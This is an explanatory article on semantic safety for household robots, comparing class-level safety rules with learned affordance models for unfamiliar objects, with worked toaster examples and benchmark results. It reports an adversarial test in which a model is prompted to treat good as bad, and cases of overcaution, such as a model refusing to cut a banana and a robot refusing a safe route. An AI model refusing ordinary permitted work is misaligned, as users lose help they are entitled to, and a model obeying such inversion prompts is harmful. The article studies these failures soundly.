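# Do robot safety rules carry over to unfamiliar objects? Class-level rules and learned affordances

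## What does it take for a safety rule to cover an object the robot has never seen?

For most of its history, robot safety has meant physical safety: the arm should not hit anyone, press too hard or drop its load. Engineers can express that as a set of physical states to avoid, and decades of control theory help them do it. But a household robot can also cause harm without a collision or excess force. If it sets a soft toy on a hot stove, for example, the toy may catch fire. *Semantic safety* means avoiding this kind of harm, which depends on what objects are and how people use them.

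Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, describe semantic safety as a large set of common-sense constraints, such as never serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, add two examples of unsafe actions: leaving a blanket on a space heater and handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. They see no clear border between physical and semantic safety. A judgement is more semantic when it depends more on context and when the harm takes longer to follow the mistake.

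Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) and Sermanet and colleagues both conclude that nobody will finish a list of forbidden items, such as forks in the toaster or foil in the microwave, for a home, where new things keep arriving. Somebody might finish one for a factory line, where the same parts arrive every day. An object's name also often doesn't settle whether it is dangerous. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues point out that a cup of water needs different handling near electronics from an empty cup, so "cup" would belong both on the list and off it. Whether an action is acceptable also depends on the robot's job. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot grasping a chainsaw to cut through a table leg, which may be fine for a demolition robot but is plainly wrong for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

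### Rules for classes, models of effects

One way to cover unlisted objects is to write a *class-level rule*, a safety rule about a class of objects instead of specific items. The rule-writer can define the class by kind ("keep knives away from children") or by property ("keep conductive items away from live appliances"). Defining it by property can cover more unfamiliar objects, because the rule-writer doesn't need to have foreseen that kind of object. But something other than the rule then has to determine whether the object in the gripper is conductive.

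Even vaguer rules can cover objects they don't mention. Sermanet and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model (VLM, a model that takes images and text and answers in text), a set of written rules and a scene in which a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model flagged the instruction under a rule about addressing potential hazards, particularly fire and electricity. The rule doesn't mention stoves, but it applied because the model had already learned that an unattended flame is a fire hazard. The more general a rule is, the more its coverage depends on the knowledge of whatever interprets it.

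The other way to cover objects missing from the list starts with affordances, a concept from psychology. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, James J. Gibson used "affordance" for whatever an environment offers an animal, good or bad. A surface affords standing if it is level, flat, wide and rigid enough for the particular animal, so a pond can support a water bug but not a large mammal. Similarly, a human hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. Affordances can also be harmful. A knife affords cutting or being cut, depending on how one handles it, and a metal object affords grasping, but if it carries a current, it affords electric shock.

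Gibson also held that perceiving an affordance does not require classifying the object. A person can throw a stone, weigh down papers with it or hammer with it without deciding what to call it. If that is right, a robot would not need a name for an unseen object to perceive its affordances.

Gibson argued that the light reaching the eye specifies the basic affordances. This is plausible for affordances that depend on size, slope or distance, but much less so for those that depend on electric current. He acknowledged that a thing "may not look like what it is", and his own exceptions include the shock hidden in a radio cabinet, acid mistaken for water, and a closed glass door that a person walks into because the light specified open air.

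Robotics needed a version that a program could store. Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues (2007), in *To afford or not to afford*, wrote an affordance as a relation between an effect, an object and an action:

(effect, (entity, behavior))

In one worked example, a hypothetical humanoid lifts a black can with its right hand and stores the effect, entity and behaviour as (lifted, (black-can, lift-with-right-hand)). It then does the same with a blue can. Each record describes a single trial, and the robot can't use it alone to predict what will happen with other objects. To make predictions, the robot groups all the entities that give the same effect under the same behaviour into an *entity equivalence class* and extracts what they share. The cans differ in colour, so the robot ignores colour and can expect a green can, which it has never touched, to lift as well.

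Grouping objects by shared features lets a robot apply its experience to an object it has never seen, but Şahin and colleagues left open how the robot should discover those features. They also noted a chicken-and-egg problem: before the robot can group a blue can with a red one, it must know that a blue blob rising and a red blob rising count as the same effect.

Rules about materials have a further problem, because the "entity" in the formula is the object as the robot perceives it. A camera image shows shape and colour but not conductivity, so a robot that groups objects by appearance could easily class a painted steel tool with plastic ones.

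Here, an *affordance* is what an object allows a given agent to do, and with what effect. A *learned affordance model* is trained on data to predict which actions an object allows or what effect an action will have. *Contextual Affordances for Safe Exploration in Robotic Scenarios* (Ye, Sandoval and colleagues, 2024) follows an earlier survey in sorting affordance methods by what the robot knows beforehand. The robot may look up a relation it has met before, extend partial knowledge from something similar, or start with no knowledge and learn by acting. It can't simply look up a relation for an object it has never seen, and learning by acting is unsafe when the action could cause a short circuit.

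In a simulation by Ye and colleagues, a robot arm learns to clean a table with a cup on it. Wiping with the cup still in the way is likely to break the cup, and wiping with the cup in the gripper is impossible, so whether the arm can wipe safely depends on the state of the scene. The arm uses affordance knowledge to avoid unsafe and impossible actions as it explores. Ye and colleagues generated that knowledge artificially, at 90% accuracy, so they did not test whether a robot could perceive it.

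### Three ways of being new

An *unseen object* is one that is missing from the rule-writer's list or from the training data. The easiest case is a new item in a known category, such as a kitchen knife with an odd green handle. A rule about knives covers it once the robot recognises it as a knife.

An object from a new category with a known property is harder to cover. Suppose the rule-writer never thought of tuning forks and the robot has no name for them. A rule about cutlery would not cover a tuning fork, but a rule about conductive things would, provided the robot can tell that it is steel.

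Rules may also fail to cover a hazard that nobody described. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The arm never touches the pitcher, but the cord drags it off the table. A rule about keeping the arm clear of glass wouldn't prevent this, even if the robot had handled many lamps and pitchers. A rule-writer could instead write a rule about outcomes, such as "do not damage the pitcher", but the robot would then need something like a learned affordance model to predict which of its motions would cause damage.

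### From object to motion

Whichever approach a designer picks, the protection has to travel through four links:

1. The robot senses the object.
2. It assigns the object a category or a property. For a written rule this is *grounding*, deciding from sensor data which real objects a word in the rule applies to.
3. It decides that a hazard applies here, to this object near that one.
4. It constrains its motion accordingly, for instance through a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed movement and changes or blocks it.

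Tsai and colleagues trace a longer path, with six elements from the task's objective to the physical outcome, and warn that success at one step does not mean success at the next. The steps need not be separate pieces of software. A vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and an instruction directly into movements, may have no separate component for grounding, but it will still do harm if its internal processing does not distinguish steel from plastic.

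A robot's sensors limit which hazards its safety rules can cover. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot cannot reason about hazards its sensors cannot perceive. For example, a robot with no sense of smell cannot detect spoiled milk before serving it.

A safety filter enforces whatever constraint it receives, even a wrong one. Tsai and colleagues describe CORE, a navigation system that infers rules from camera images and then keeps the robot inside the resulting boundaries. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or misplacing the boundary, not from failing to enforce correct boundaries.

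The last link can also fail on its own. A robot may know that a cup holds water and still spill it if its stopping motion doesn't account for the liquid. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which a Franka arm, a common laboratory robot, made an emergency stop while carrying water. When the control method ignored the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. A stop that accounted for the liquid took 0.87 seconds and kept the tilt to 5.3 degrees.

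As an illustration, if each of the four links held 95% of the time and they failed independently, the whole chain would hold about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The 95% figure is invented, and real links probably do not fail independently, since one bad camera view can cause several to fail at once.

### Four utensils and a toaster

Suppose a robot is working beside a plugged-in toaster with exposed heating wires. Its rule is to keep conductive items away from live appliances. A person hands it four utensils it has never seen: a bare steel skewer, a black-coated steel turner that looks like plastic, a grey plastic spoon that looks like metal, and a damp wooden spoon.

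Conductivity, in siemens per metre (S/m), measures how readily a material carries current. The figures below are rough values at room temperature.

| Utensil | Conductivity (S/m) | What the class-level rule needs | What the learned affordance model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare steel skewer | 1 to 7 million | The robot counts it as conductive | A prediction that touching a wire makes a path for current, as well as the usual one that skewers pierce food |
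| Black-coated steel turner | 1 to 7 million in the steel, almost nothing in an intact plastic coating | The robot counts it as conductive although it looks like plastic | A prediction based on the steel core, including what happens where the coating has worn through |
| Grey plastic spoon | About 10⁻²¹ (for PET, a common plastic) | The robot does not count it as conductive although it looks like metal | A prediction that no meaningful current flows |
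| Damp wooden spoon | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | The robot notices the damp, since "wood" alone suggests an insulator | A prediction that changes with moisture while the shape stays the same |

The wooden spoon is harder to classify because its conductivity depends on how much moisture it holds. Weatherwax and Stamm (1945), in *The electrical resistivity of resin-treated wood and laminated hydrolyzed-wood and paper-base plastics*, put dry wood among the excellent insulators, with a resistivity equivalent to a conductivity of roughly 10⁻¹⁶ S/m. At 30% moisture, when the wood fibres are saturated, its conductivity is at least a hundred billion times higher. The increase probably begins well before that, because water seems to form an unbroken path through the wood at about 16% moisture.

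Damp wood does conduct electricity, but far less well than steel. A steel skewer 30 centimetres long and 3 millimetres thick has a resistance of a few hundredths of an ohm. A saturated wooden handle of the same length and one square centimetre in section has a resistance of between 3 and 30 million ohms, which at 230 volts would let through less than a tenth of a milliamp. Salt or a film of water on the surface would raise that current. Under the rule, an object is either conductive or not, so somebody has to decide how well it must conduct to count. Any threshold in this range would classify steel and plastic correctly, but it might misclassify the damp spoon.

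A robot can't always tell by looking whether a toaster is live. A glowing wire obviously is, but a cold one looks the same with or without a voltage on it. The robot must know whether the appliance is live to apply the rule correctly, and its affordance model needs the same information to predict a shock or a short circuit. A rule-writer could change "live" to "plugged in", which a camera can often check, and accept that the robot will then refuse some harmless jobs.

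The grey plastic spoon passes the conductivity rule, but it may melt on the wires if they are hot. A rule about conductive items doesn't cover that risk, and neither does a model trained only to predict where current will flow.

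## How do class-level rules work, and where do they fail on unfamiliar objects?

The rule "keep conductive items away from live appliances" covers a waffle iron as well as a toaster, although it mentions neither. This saves a lot of work because these hazards come from combinations of objects. With 220 categories of object and 42 kinds of appliance and furniture, a person would otherwise have to judge 9,240 pairings separately.

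People can also read a written rule, argue about it and change it. Sermanet and colleagues argue that written rules are still useful for a VLM with common sense, because models differ in what they have learned, and the small, fast models a robot needs for quick reactions may lack safety knowledge that larger ones have. A shared set of rules holds all of them to one standard. When a model refuses an instruction, it can cite the rule it applied, so a person who disagrees knows which rule to edit.

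The best argument for rules is probably that they can be enforced. Once someone has translated a rule into distances and speeds, a controller can keep the arm within those limits, no matter which software proposed the motion.

### Properties that new objects inherit

Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) wrote the safety rules in *SAFEMANIP*, a benchmark for simulated robots, in terms of properties. The benchmark draws on ManipVerse, an ontology, or structured catalogue, of things and their properties. ManipVerse covers 262 entities (220 object categories and 42 classes of fixture, such as microwaves and sinks) and 60 properties, with 1,569 associations between the two, or about six properties per entity.

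Each entity is classified in four separate trees, by kind (meat is a food), hazard (contamination), affordance (microwavable) and role (a movable object or a heating fixture). Some properties come from the simulator's data and some from fixed common-sense rules, such as "uncooked meat is raw". The team added the rest with help from a language model and checked them against real settings.

The safety rules refer to these properties, not to particular items. If somebody adds a new sausage to the catalogue and files it as raw meat, every rule about raw food applies to it at once, and nobody has to write new rules for it. But somebody still has to list the objects, in the catalogue rather than in the rules. An object missing from the catalogue has no recorded properties, so no property rule applies to it, and a robot that finds one in a kitchen has to classify it itself.

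Huang and colleagues write their rules in *linear temporal logic over finite traces* (LTLf), a notation for statements about a sequence of moments that comes to an end. The symbol □ means "at every moment", ◇ means "at some later moment", and U means "until". None of SafeManip's rules concerns electricity, but the toaster rule would look like this in the same form:

□( Held(x) ∧ Conductive(x) ∧ Appliance(y) ∧ Live(y) → ¬Near(x, y) )

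A class-level rule might be that the robot must never hold a conductive object near a live appliance. The software can make a copy of the rule for each pair of objects in the scene and check every copy as the robot moves. SafeManip's monitor checks its own rules 20 times per simulated second.

Time matters more in the rule about raw food. After touching raw meat, the robot must be sanitised before it touches anything clean. A check of the final scene would miss a violation, since a clean bowl looks the same after the robot touches it.

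Such rules are hard to write precisely. One readable template requires a robot that has grasped an object to keep the grasp stable until it releases the object. An episode that ends while the robot is still holding a cup breaks the literal rule, because the release never comes. An object that slips out of a closing gripper may satisfy it, because the slip can register as a release. Huang and colleagues replaced this rule with two others. One allows an episode to end while the robot is still holding the object, and the other detects objects that drop without a proper release. With similar changes elsewhere, ten readable templates became 20 enforced rules built from 52 true-or-false statements, so the templates don't exactly match the rules that the monitor checks.

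### Seven policies in simulated kitchens

Huang and colleagues used these rules to audit seven robot policies (trained models that control a robot), six of which are VLAs. Five of them (π0, π0.5, GR00T N1.5, GR00T N1.6 and RLDX-1) attempted 50 tasks in a simulated kitchen called RoboCasa365. Those five, plus OpenVLA and Cosmos Policy, also attempted 40 simpler tabletop tasks in another simulator, LIBERO. Each policy tried each of its tasks 50 times.

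The policies broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of attempts in the kitchen and in 3% to 27% on the tabletop. Some of these attempts still counted as successes. If a benchmark checks only where a plate ends up, a robot that delivers it to the right place gets a full score even if it hits other things on the way.

A policy that barely moves will break few rules, so Huang and colleagues also divided the number of violations by the number of times a rule came into play. On the tabletop, more successful policies had lower violation rates (a correlation of −0.99). In the kitchen, they tended to have higher rates (+0.66), but with only five policies this correlation was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that more capable robots are more dangerous.

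A more informative comparison tested three training methods for one model, GR00T N1.5, in ten kitchens with objects that were not in its pretraining data. Success rose from 17.8% with the weakest method to 54.7% with the strongest, but the robot did not become safer each time a rule applied, with violations per opportunity staying between 0.049 and 0.055. The stronger versions held objects more steadily but more often failed to get them into the intended container.

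The audit shows less about semantic safety than these numbers may suggest. In the comparison of training methods, collisions and checks made before starting a skill accounted for 88% of the times any rule applied. The raw-food rule depends most on object properties, and all the policies broke it often. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, which begin with raw food already touching boards and plates.

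The monitor also gets all the information it needs from the simulator, including positions, contacts and object properties, such as whether a steak is raw. The audit therefore tests whether policies behave acceptably when the monitor has perfect information about the objects, and it does not test grounding. Huang and colleagues identify grounding as the main obstacle to using the rules on real hardware, where the system would have to infer object properties from camera images and would sometimes get them wrong.

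Huang and colleagues also tested whether adding safety instructions to the prompt would make a policy safer. With its ordinary prompt, a version of GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 43.9% of attempts and had a violation rate of 71.8%. A short safety prompt lowered the success rate to 26.4% and the violation rate to 69.4%. A long prompt that spelled out the rules category by category lowered them to 6.9% and 65.1%. Both prompts reduced success much more than they reduced violations. The researchers call this test exploratory, and another policy might respond better.

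### From a rule to a speed limit

SafeManip's monitor checks a motion after the robot has made it, while the safety filter in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) changes the motion beforehand.

The robot first builds a three-dimensional map of the scene from 50 to 200 images with depth information, and labels each object in it. A language model, GPT-4o, then compares the object in the gripper with each object on the map. It decides whether holding one in any of 12 positions relative to the other, such as above, under or around it, would be unsafe, whether the robot should approach with extra caution, and whether it may tilt what it is carrying. For a cup of water and a laptop, GPT-4o decides that holding the cup above the laptop is unsafe, that the robot should be cautious, and that it must keep the cup upright.

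The software then turns each unsafe relation into a region of space. For "above the laptop", it fits a smooth shape around the laptop and stretches it upwards beyond the robot's reach. The filter keeps the gripper out of that region using a *control barrier function*, a quantity h that is positive outside the region, zero on its boundary and negative inside it. The filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as the gripper approaches the boundary.

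The toaster makes a simple example. Let D be the distance from the gripper to the toaster, and let d = 0.30 m be the closest that a conductive item may come. Define

h = D² − d²

and require that

dh/dt ≥ −h

with time in seconds. If the toaster stands still and the gripper approaches it directly at speed v, then D shrinks at rate v and dh/dt = −2Dv. The requirement becomes 2Dv ≤ D² − d², or

v ≤ (D² − d²) / 2D

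At a distance of 0.50 m, h is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 and 2D is 1.00, so the gripper may approach at no more than 0.16 m/s. The limit falls to about 0.09 m/s at 0.40 m, about 0.01 m/s at 0.31 m, and zero at 0.30 m. If another program requests 0.25 m/s at 0.50 m, the filter substitutes the closest permitted motion, which is 0.16 m/s. Brunke and colleagues produce "caution" by making the limit stricter. Requiring dh/dt ≥ −h/4 would cut the permitted speed at 0.50 m to 0.04 m/s.

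As long as the condition holds, h can shrink towards zero but never pass it, so a gripper that starts outside the boundary stays outside. This mathematical guarantee holds however good or bad the program proposing the motions is, but it requires the arm to move as commanded and the robot to locate the toaster correctly.

The filter also works only if the constraint exists. Suppose the robot is holding the black-coated steel turner and has labelled it non-conductive. The rule's condition then evaluates to false, so the software never creates the boundary around the toaster. The filter still selects the permitted motion closest to the requested one, but with nothing forbidden near the toaster, it leaves the requested motion unchanged. At 0.25 m/s, the turner crosses the 0.30 m line after 0.8 seconds. An ordinary collision constraint may keep it from hitting the toaster's case, but won't keep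 the blade out of the slots if the robot treats them as free space.

The guarantee still holds formally, because it covers only the constraints on the robot's list, and the list is empty. A SafeManip-style monitor relying on the same wrong label would record no violation, because it would record no occasion on which the rule applied. The opposite mistake is much less serious. If the robot labels the grey plastic spoon conductive, it keeps a harmless spoon 30 cm from the toaster.

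### A sponge, a cup and a microwave

Brunke and colleagues tested the filter on a real Franka arm that a person steered remotely. They compared the filter with no filter and with one that prevents only collisions and breaches of the arm's own limits. The figures below are the average share of time the arm was breaking at least one constraint.

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Collision-only filter | Semantic filter |
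|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | Cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

The collision-only filter was enough for the sponge, because a dry sponge is allowed to pass over a book, but it prevented very little with the cup of water. In a real kitchen, the semantic filter also stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. The semantic filter didn't seem to slow people down. In a small user study, operators moved 132 bottles an hour with it and 120 without it.

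The zeros in the last column are impressive as control engineering, but they count only breaches of the constraints that the system had generated. A hazard that the language model missed would not appear in the table. To check for missed hazards, Brunke and colleagues compared the model's output with just over 50 constraints that they had written themselves. The model's output included 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it produced were correct, so about two in five were unnecessary. The figures for new objects could well be worse, because the researchers had adjusted the prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on this set.

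Unfamiliar objects cause trouble at an earlier stage, when the system labels each object on the map. It compares the object's image with the category names in ScanNet200, a dataset of indoor scenes, and picks the closest match. A waffle iron therefore gets a label even if the list has no such category. The label "toaster" would do no harm, but it may instead be "box", and nothing in that label would prompt the language model to mention electricity. For the object in the gripper, names like "dry sponge" and "cup of water" already include the property that determines what is safe. The trials show that the filter acts correctly on such names, but not that a robot could produce them from what it sees.

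### Who writes the rules

Huang and colleagues wrote SafeManip's rules by hand, guided by two American government documents, a technical manual on workplace hazards and a food hygiene code. These documents are a sensible starting point because experts have already debated their contents, but neither was written for home robots.

Sermanet and colleagues instead generated rules from photographs taken by robots and people doing everyday tasks. They used a VLM to propose a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator to draw it. They then used the VLM to write good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. Their software assembled these rules into a "constitution", keeping a new rule only if it added something and didn't conflict with those already there.

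With their best constitution, the model's yes-or-no judgements about which instructions are undesirable matched people's judgements 84.3% of the time on the ASIMOV Benchmark. This figure is the average of two tests. In normal use, the model scored 87.7%, against 83.6% with no constitution. In the other test, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but to stick to its constitution, and it scored 80.9%, against 33.6% without one.

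The rules therefore added about four percentage points for a well-behaved model and far more for a corrupted one. The comparison somewhat overstates their benefit, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. Because the benchmark consists of text and images, a high score also doesn't mean that a robot would carry out its judgements correctly.

A language model can also write temporal-logic rules directly, but Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) found in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* that unchecked rules can be incomplete or wrong on long tasks.

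A third possibility is to infer the rules while the robot is operating. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) introduces CORE, the navigation system that Tsai and colleagues discuss. Its designers give it only a general instruction to behave safely. As the robot moves, a VLM uses the camera image to write short constraints such as AROUND(wet_floor_sign), which marks the area around the sign as unsafe. Other software finds the sign in the image, projects the unsafe area onto a map of the floor, and keeps the robot out of it with a control barrier function.

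In 60 simulated trials, half of which steered the robot towards a hazard, CORE behaved correctly in 95%. Ravichandran and colleagues also tested a version in which a language model wrote the rules before the robot set off, without seeing the building. It prevented only 16.6% of the unsafe journeys, compared with 93.3% for CORE. Its generic rules about avoiding hazard indicators worked for prominent warning signs and little else. A third version, which received the correct rules for each place in advance, did slightly better than CORE, so rules written beforehand can work well if their author knows the place.

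CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 trials (86.6%) on a real four-legged robot. An over-cautious rule caused one of the four failures by making the robot refuse a safe route, and grounding errors caused the other three.

Unlike Brunke and colleagues, Ravichandran and colleagues try to include such errors in their guarantee. They estimated from 100 test images how often the VLM misses a hazard, and derived a guarantee that at least 90% of journeys will stay safe. The guarantee holds only if the VLM does about as well in the new place as on the test images, and it may not do as well with unfamiliar objects.

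The VLM also took 4.1 seconds per image to infer rules, and in two of the simulated trials the right rule arrived too late. An arm moving at 0.16 m/s covers about 65 cm in that time, more than the distance to the toaster in the example above. CORE's hazards were things a camera can recognise, such as traffic cones and forklifts, so its results provide little evidence about hazards that depend on what an object is made of.

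### The rack that belongs in the microwave

"Never put metal in a microwave" is a good rule for forks, and it covers the metal cup in Brunke and colleagues' kitchen. But some microwaves come with a metal rack designed for use inside them, and a robot that follows the rule won't put the rack back after washing it. The rule is too broad because being metal is only a rough proxy for being hazardous in a microwave.

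Sermanet and colleagues found a similar case in a live test where their model judged instructions through a video call. Its constitution included a rule protecting fragile items, and the model decided that a banana was fragile and that nobody should cut it. Bananas do bruise easily, so the model was more or less right about the property. But the rule-writer meant things that people want to keep whole, which isn't what "fragile" means.

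An over-broad rule makes a robot less useful, and the obvious fix is to add an exception, such as "except the rack supplied with this oven". The robot then has to tell that rack from a cooling rack of about the same size, which may be harder than telling metal from plastic. If it mistakes the cooling rack for the supplied one, it will allow what the rule was meant to prevent, which can be dangerous.

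Class-level rules also accumulate exceptions. Sermanet and colleagues automated the search for these: a language model generates a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule to handle it, and repeats the process. Ten rounds expanded a constitution of 128 rules and about 12,500 characters to about 298,000 characters, the length of a short novel. This expanded version is the one that scored 84.3%. Accuracy in normal use rose from 85.6% to 87.7%, compared with 85.1% for Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which total 370 characters.

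The longer text helped the corrupted model much more, raising its score from 63.4% to 80.9%. But few owners will read 298,000 characters to find out why their robot won't slice a banana, so the amendments remove much of the readability that made written rules attractive.

More amendments don't always help, either. Ten rounds of amendments to the Three Laws lowered their average score from 75.1% to 67.7%. A moderate amount of amendment looks better, since another constitution, with 32 rules and two rounds of amendments, reached 82.3% in about 12,500 characters.

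### The damp spoon and the slice of bread

The toaster rule has the opposite fault with the damp wooden spoon, where it is too narrow. If the robot's catalogue lists wood as an insulator, the rule doesn't apply to the spoon, wet or dry. In the mildest case this omission does no harm, because the earlier calculation showed that the current through the damp wood itself would be tiny. But a spoon straight out of salted pasta water has a conducting film on its surface and may drip into the toaster. Most of the danger comes from this salt water, which the rule doesn't cover because it classifies the spoon by its material.

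A rule-writer could lower the threshold so that anything about as conductive as damp wood counts as conductive. But bread is moist and salty, so it would very probably count too, and the robot could no longer make toast. No single threshold seems to separate the wet spoon from the bread, because the difference that matters is that toasters are made for bread, whatever its conductivity.

A finer property works better. The rule-writer can add Wet(x) and use the same pattern as the rule about raw food:

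□( Wet(x) ∧ Live(y) → ( (¬Near(x, y) U Dry(x)) ∨ □¬Near(x, y) ) )

Once x is wet and y is live, x must stay away from y until x is dry. The part after ∨ covers an episode that ends before x dries, so the robot doesn't break the rule merely because the recording stops.

For every new property, though, somebody must decide which objects have it. A catalogue the size of ManipVerse, with 60 properties and 262 entities, has 15,720 possible yes-or-no entries, and a sixty-first property adds 262 more. The trees save much of this work, since a property shared by all meat needs only one entry. But they can't help with wetness, which depends on the particular spoon and the moment. The robot has to observe it, and even properties that stay the same, such as material, are hard to recognise.

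A robot also has to know when a restriction ends. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. Later, somebody asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is now folded, so the robot can't see whether any paint is left, and a "cleaned" note in its task record shows only that the robot once meant to clean it. Tsai and colleagues argue that a restriction should stay in force until the robot has fresh evidence about that same object. A robot that follows this advice will sometimes treat a dry spoon as wet and spend time checking things that turn out to be fine.

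SafeManip avoids the question because its simulated kitchen has no way to sanitise anything. Once the robot has touched raw food, the restriction lasts until the episode ends.

### The cord and the pitcher

Finer properties don't help with the lamp cord caught on the glass pitcher. A robot could know every property of each object, including that the pitcher is fragile and the cord flexible, and still pull the pitcher off the table. The danger depends on how the cord lies, which a catalogue of object properties doesn't record.

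Tsai and colleagues use this thought experiment to separate failures that look alike. If the robot doesn't notice that the cord runs through the handle, it has a grounding problem. If it notices and pulls anyway, the fault comes later, perhaps in predicting the effect or in forming a constraint to prevent it. If it can't see where the cord goes, it should look from another side or ask the user. They also propose a test in which the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher stay the same, and only the cord's path changes. A robot that moves the lamp the same way both times has missed the relation, which a single trial with a free cord would not reveal.

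Some rules about pairs of objects are cheap. In ManipVerse, a rule against heating things that nobody should cook combines a property of the appliance with a property of its contents, and it covers all such pairs without a list. The toaster rule works in the same way. A rule about the cord needs something more, namely a predicate that is true of two particular objects at one particular time:

□( PartOf(c, x) ∧ CaughtOn(c, z) ∧ Fragile(z) → ¬Move(x) )

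If c is part of x and has caught on a fragile object z, the robot must not move x. This rule is easy to understand, but finding the pairs of objects it applies to can take many queries. Brunke and colleagues' system checks only how the object in the gripper relates to everything else. In their most cluttered scene, with 17 objects and 12 relations, this takes about 200 queries. Checking every pair would take more than 1,600, and the robot would have to repeat many of them whenever something moved. If the language model kept producing two unnecessary constraints for every three correct ones, the arm might soon have no room to move.

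The rule-writer must also anticipate the relation. A rule about cords that catch on handles doesn't cover a tablecloth under the pitcher, or a drawer the pitcher is leaning against. The rule-writer could add a rule for each of these, but would then be making a list again, this time of the ways one object can move another.

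## How do learned affordances work, and how far do they carry over to unfamiliar objects?

Someone writing rules to protect the pitcher has to foresee hazards such as cords, tablecloths and drawers. A learned model might predict the fall from the arrangement of the scene without such a list, if its training data include enough examples of one object dragging another off a table.

A learned affordance model that works directly from image features also doesn't need to name an object's category. It can respond to a waffle iron's hinge, plates and cord, whereas Brunke and colleagues' system may label the waffle iron "box" and so miss the hazard.

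A robot can learn that danger depends on the action as well as the object. It is safe to lift an open bag of sweets slowly by the top, but not to yank it up from the bottom. A rule about bags would have to allow both or forbid both, unless it listed ways of lifting. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give other household examples, such as pouring coffee so fast that it overflows, or pulling a mug out of a cupboard so quickly that other dishes fall. Anyone can recognise the resulting mess in a photograph, but it would be very hard to write down in advance all the positions and speeds that lead to it.

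### Adding the scene to the formula

Şahin and colleagues recorded an affordance as a relation between an effect, an object and an action. To predict anything from such records, a robot needs a function, which it learns from trials:

effect = f(object, action)

Cruz, Parisi and Wermter (2018), in *Multi-modal Feedback for Affordance-driven Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, point out a gap in this version. A robot with both hands full cannot grasp a cup that it could have grasped a minute earlier. The object and the action are the same in both cases, so f has to return the same effect, and one of its two answers must be wrong. *Contextual affordances* fix this by adding the state of the scene:

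effect = f(state, object, action)

In the test scenario, a robot wipes a table that has a goblet on it. The state records what the hand holds, where the hand is, which side of the table the goblet is on, and which sides are already clean. A small neural network learns f, and the robot skips any action that the network predicts will end in a *failed state*, one from which the robot can no longer finish the task. A person can also advise the robot by voice and gesture, but the robot can reject advice that would lead to a failed state, even if it has recognised that advice with high confidence.

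This turns the affordance model into a simple safety check, but "failed state" covers only harm that stops the robot from finishing its task. If the robot scratches the table with the goblet but can still finish wiping, the scratch doesn't count.

Ye and colleagues applied the same idea to larger tables. Their simulated arm learns by trial and error, with a reward of +1 for a clean table, −1 for a failed state such as a broken cup, and a small penalty for every other step. The program picks about one action in ten at random. Before the arm takes a random action, the program looks up whether it would lead to a failed state, and allows it only if it would not.

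With this check, the arm learned better on every size of table. On a row of six cells, ordinary trial and error had not mastered the task after 100,000 steps, while the version with affordances reached an average reward of 0.75. This is good evidence that affordance knowledge makes exploration more efficient, but weaker evidence about safety, because Ye and colleagues reported rewards and did not count broken cups.

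The 90% accuracy of the check's artificial predictions suggests that it misses one dangerous action in ten. If the misses are independent, there is about a 52% chance that at least one of seven dangerous proposals gets through. In a simulation, breaking a cup means losing one point and restarting.

The arm can't apply what it learned to another table, let alone another object. The program stores the whole scene as a single number, and decoding that number requires the table's width and height. It records the cup only as a pair of coordinates, with no shape, colour or material, so it cannot represent an unfamiliar bowl.

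### From pictures to usable parts

A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen gets images, not a tidy list of facts about goblets. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UAD*, show how a model can learn affordances from images without any human labelling. They built it as follows:

1. They took 206 three-dimensional models of household objects, from 76 categories, and rendered each one from 14 viewpoints.
2. They ran the images through DINOv2, an existing vision model that had learned from large numbers of unlabelled pictures. It turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers, its *features*, and similar parts tend to get similar features.
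3. Their software attached these features to the surface of the object and grouped the surface into regions, such as a handle or a rim.
4. GPT-4o looked at the object with each region in a different colour, proposed tasks, and matched each task to one region. For a coffee mug, it might match the rim to drinking and pouring.
5. For each task, the software scored every point on the object by how closely its features resembled those of the chosen region, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for a perfect match.
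6. They trained a small network to reproduce these scores from the DINOv2 features and the text of the task. They left DINOv2 itself unchanged.

The finished model takes an image and an instruction and gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1, which can be read as how well that spot suits the task. It can work on unfamiliar objects because DINOv2 has learned from far more than 206 objects. DINOv2 gives the handle of an unfamiliar pan features much like those of other handles, so the small network highlights it. This is close to Şahin and colleagues' idea of grouping objects that give the same effect, with similarity here depending largely on DINOv2's features.

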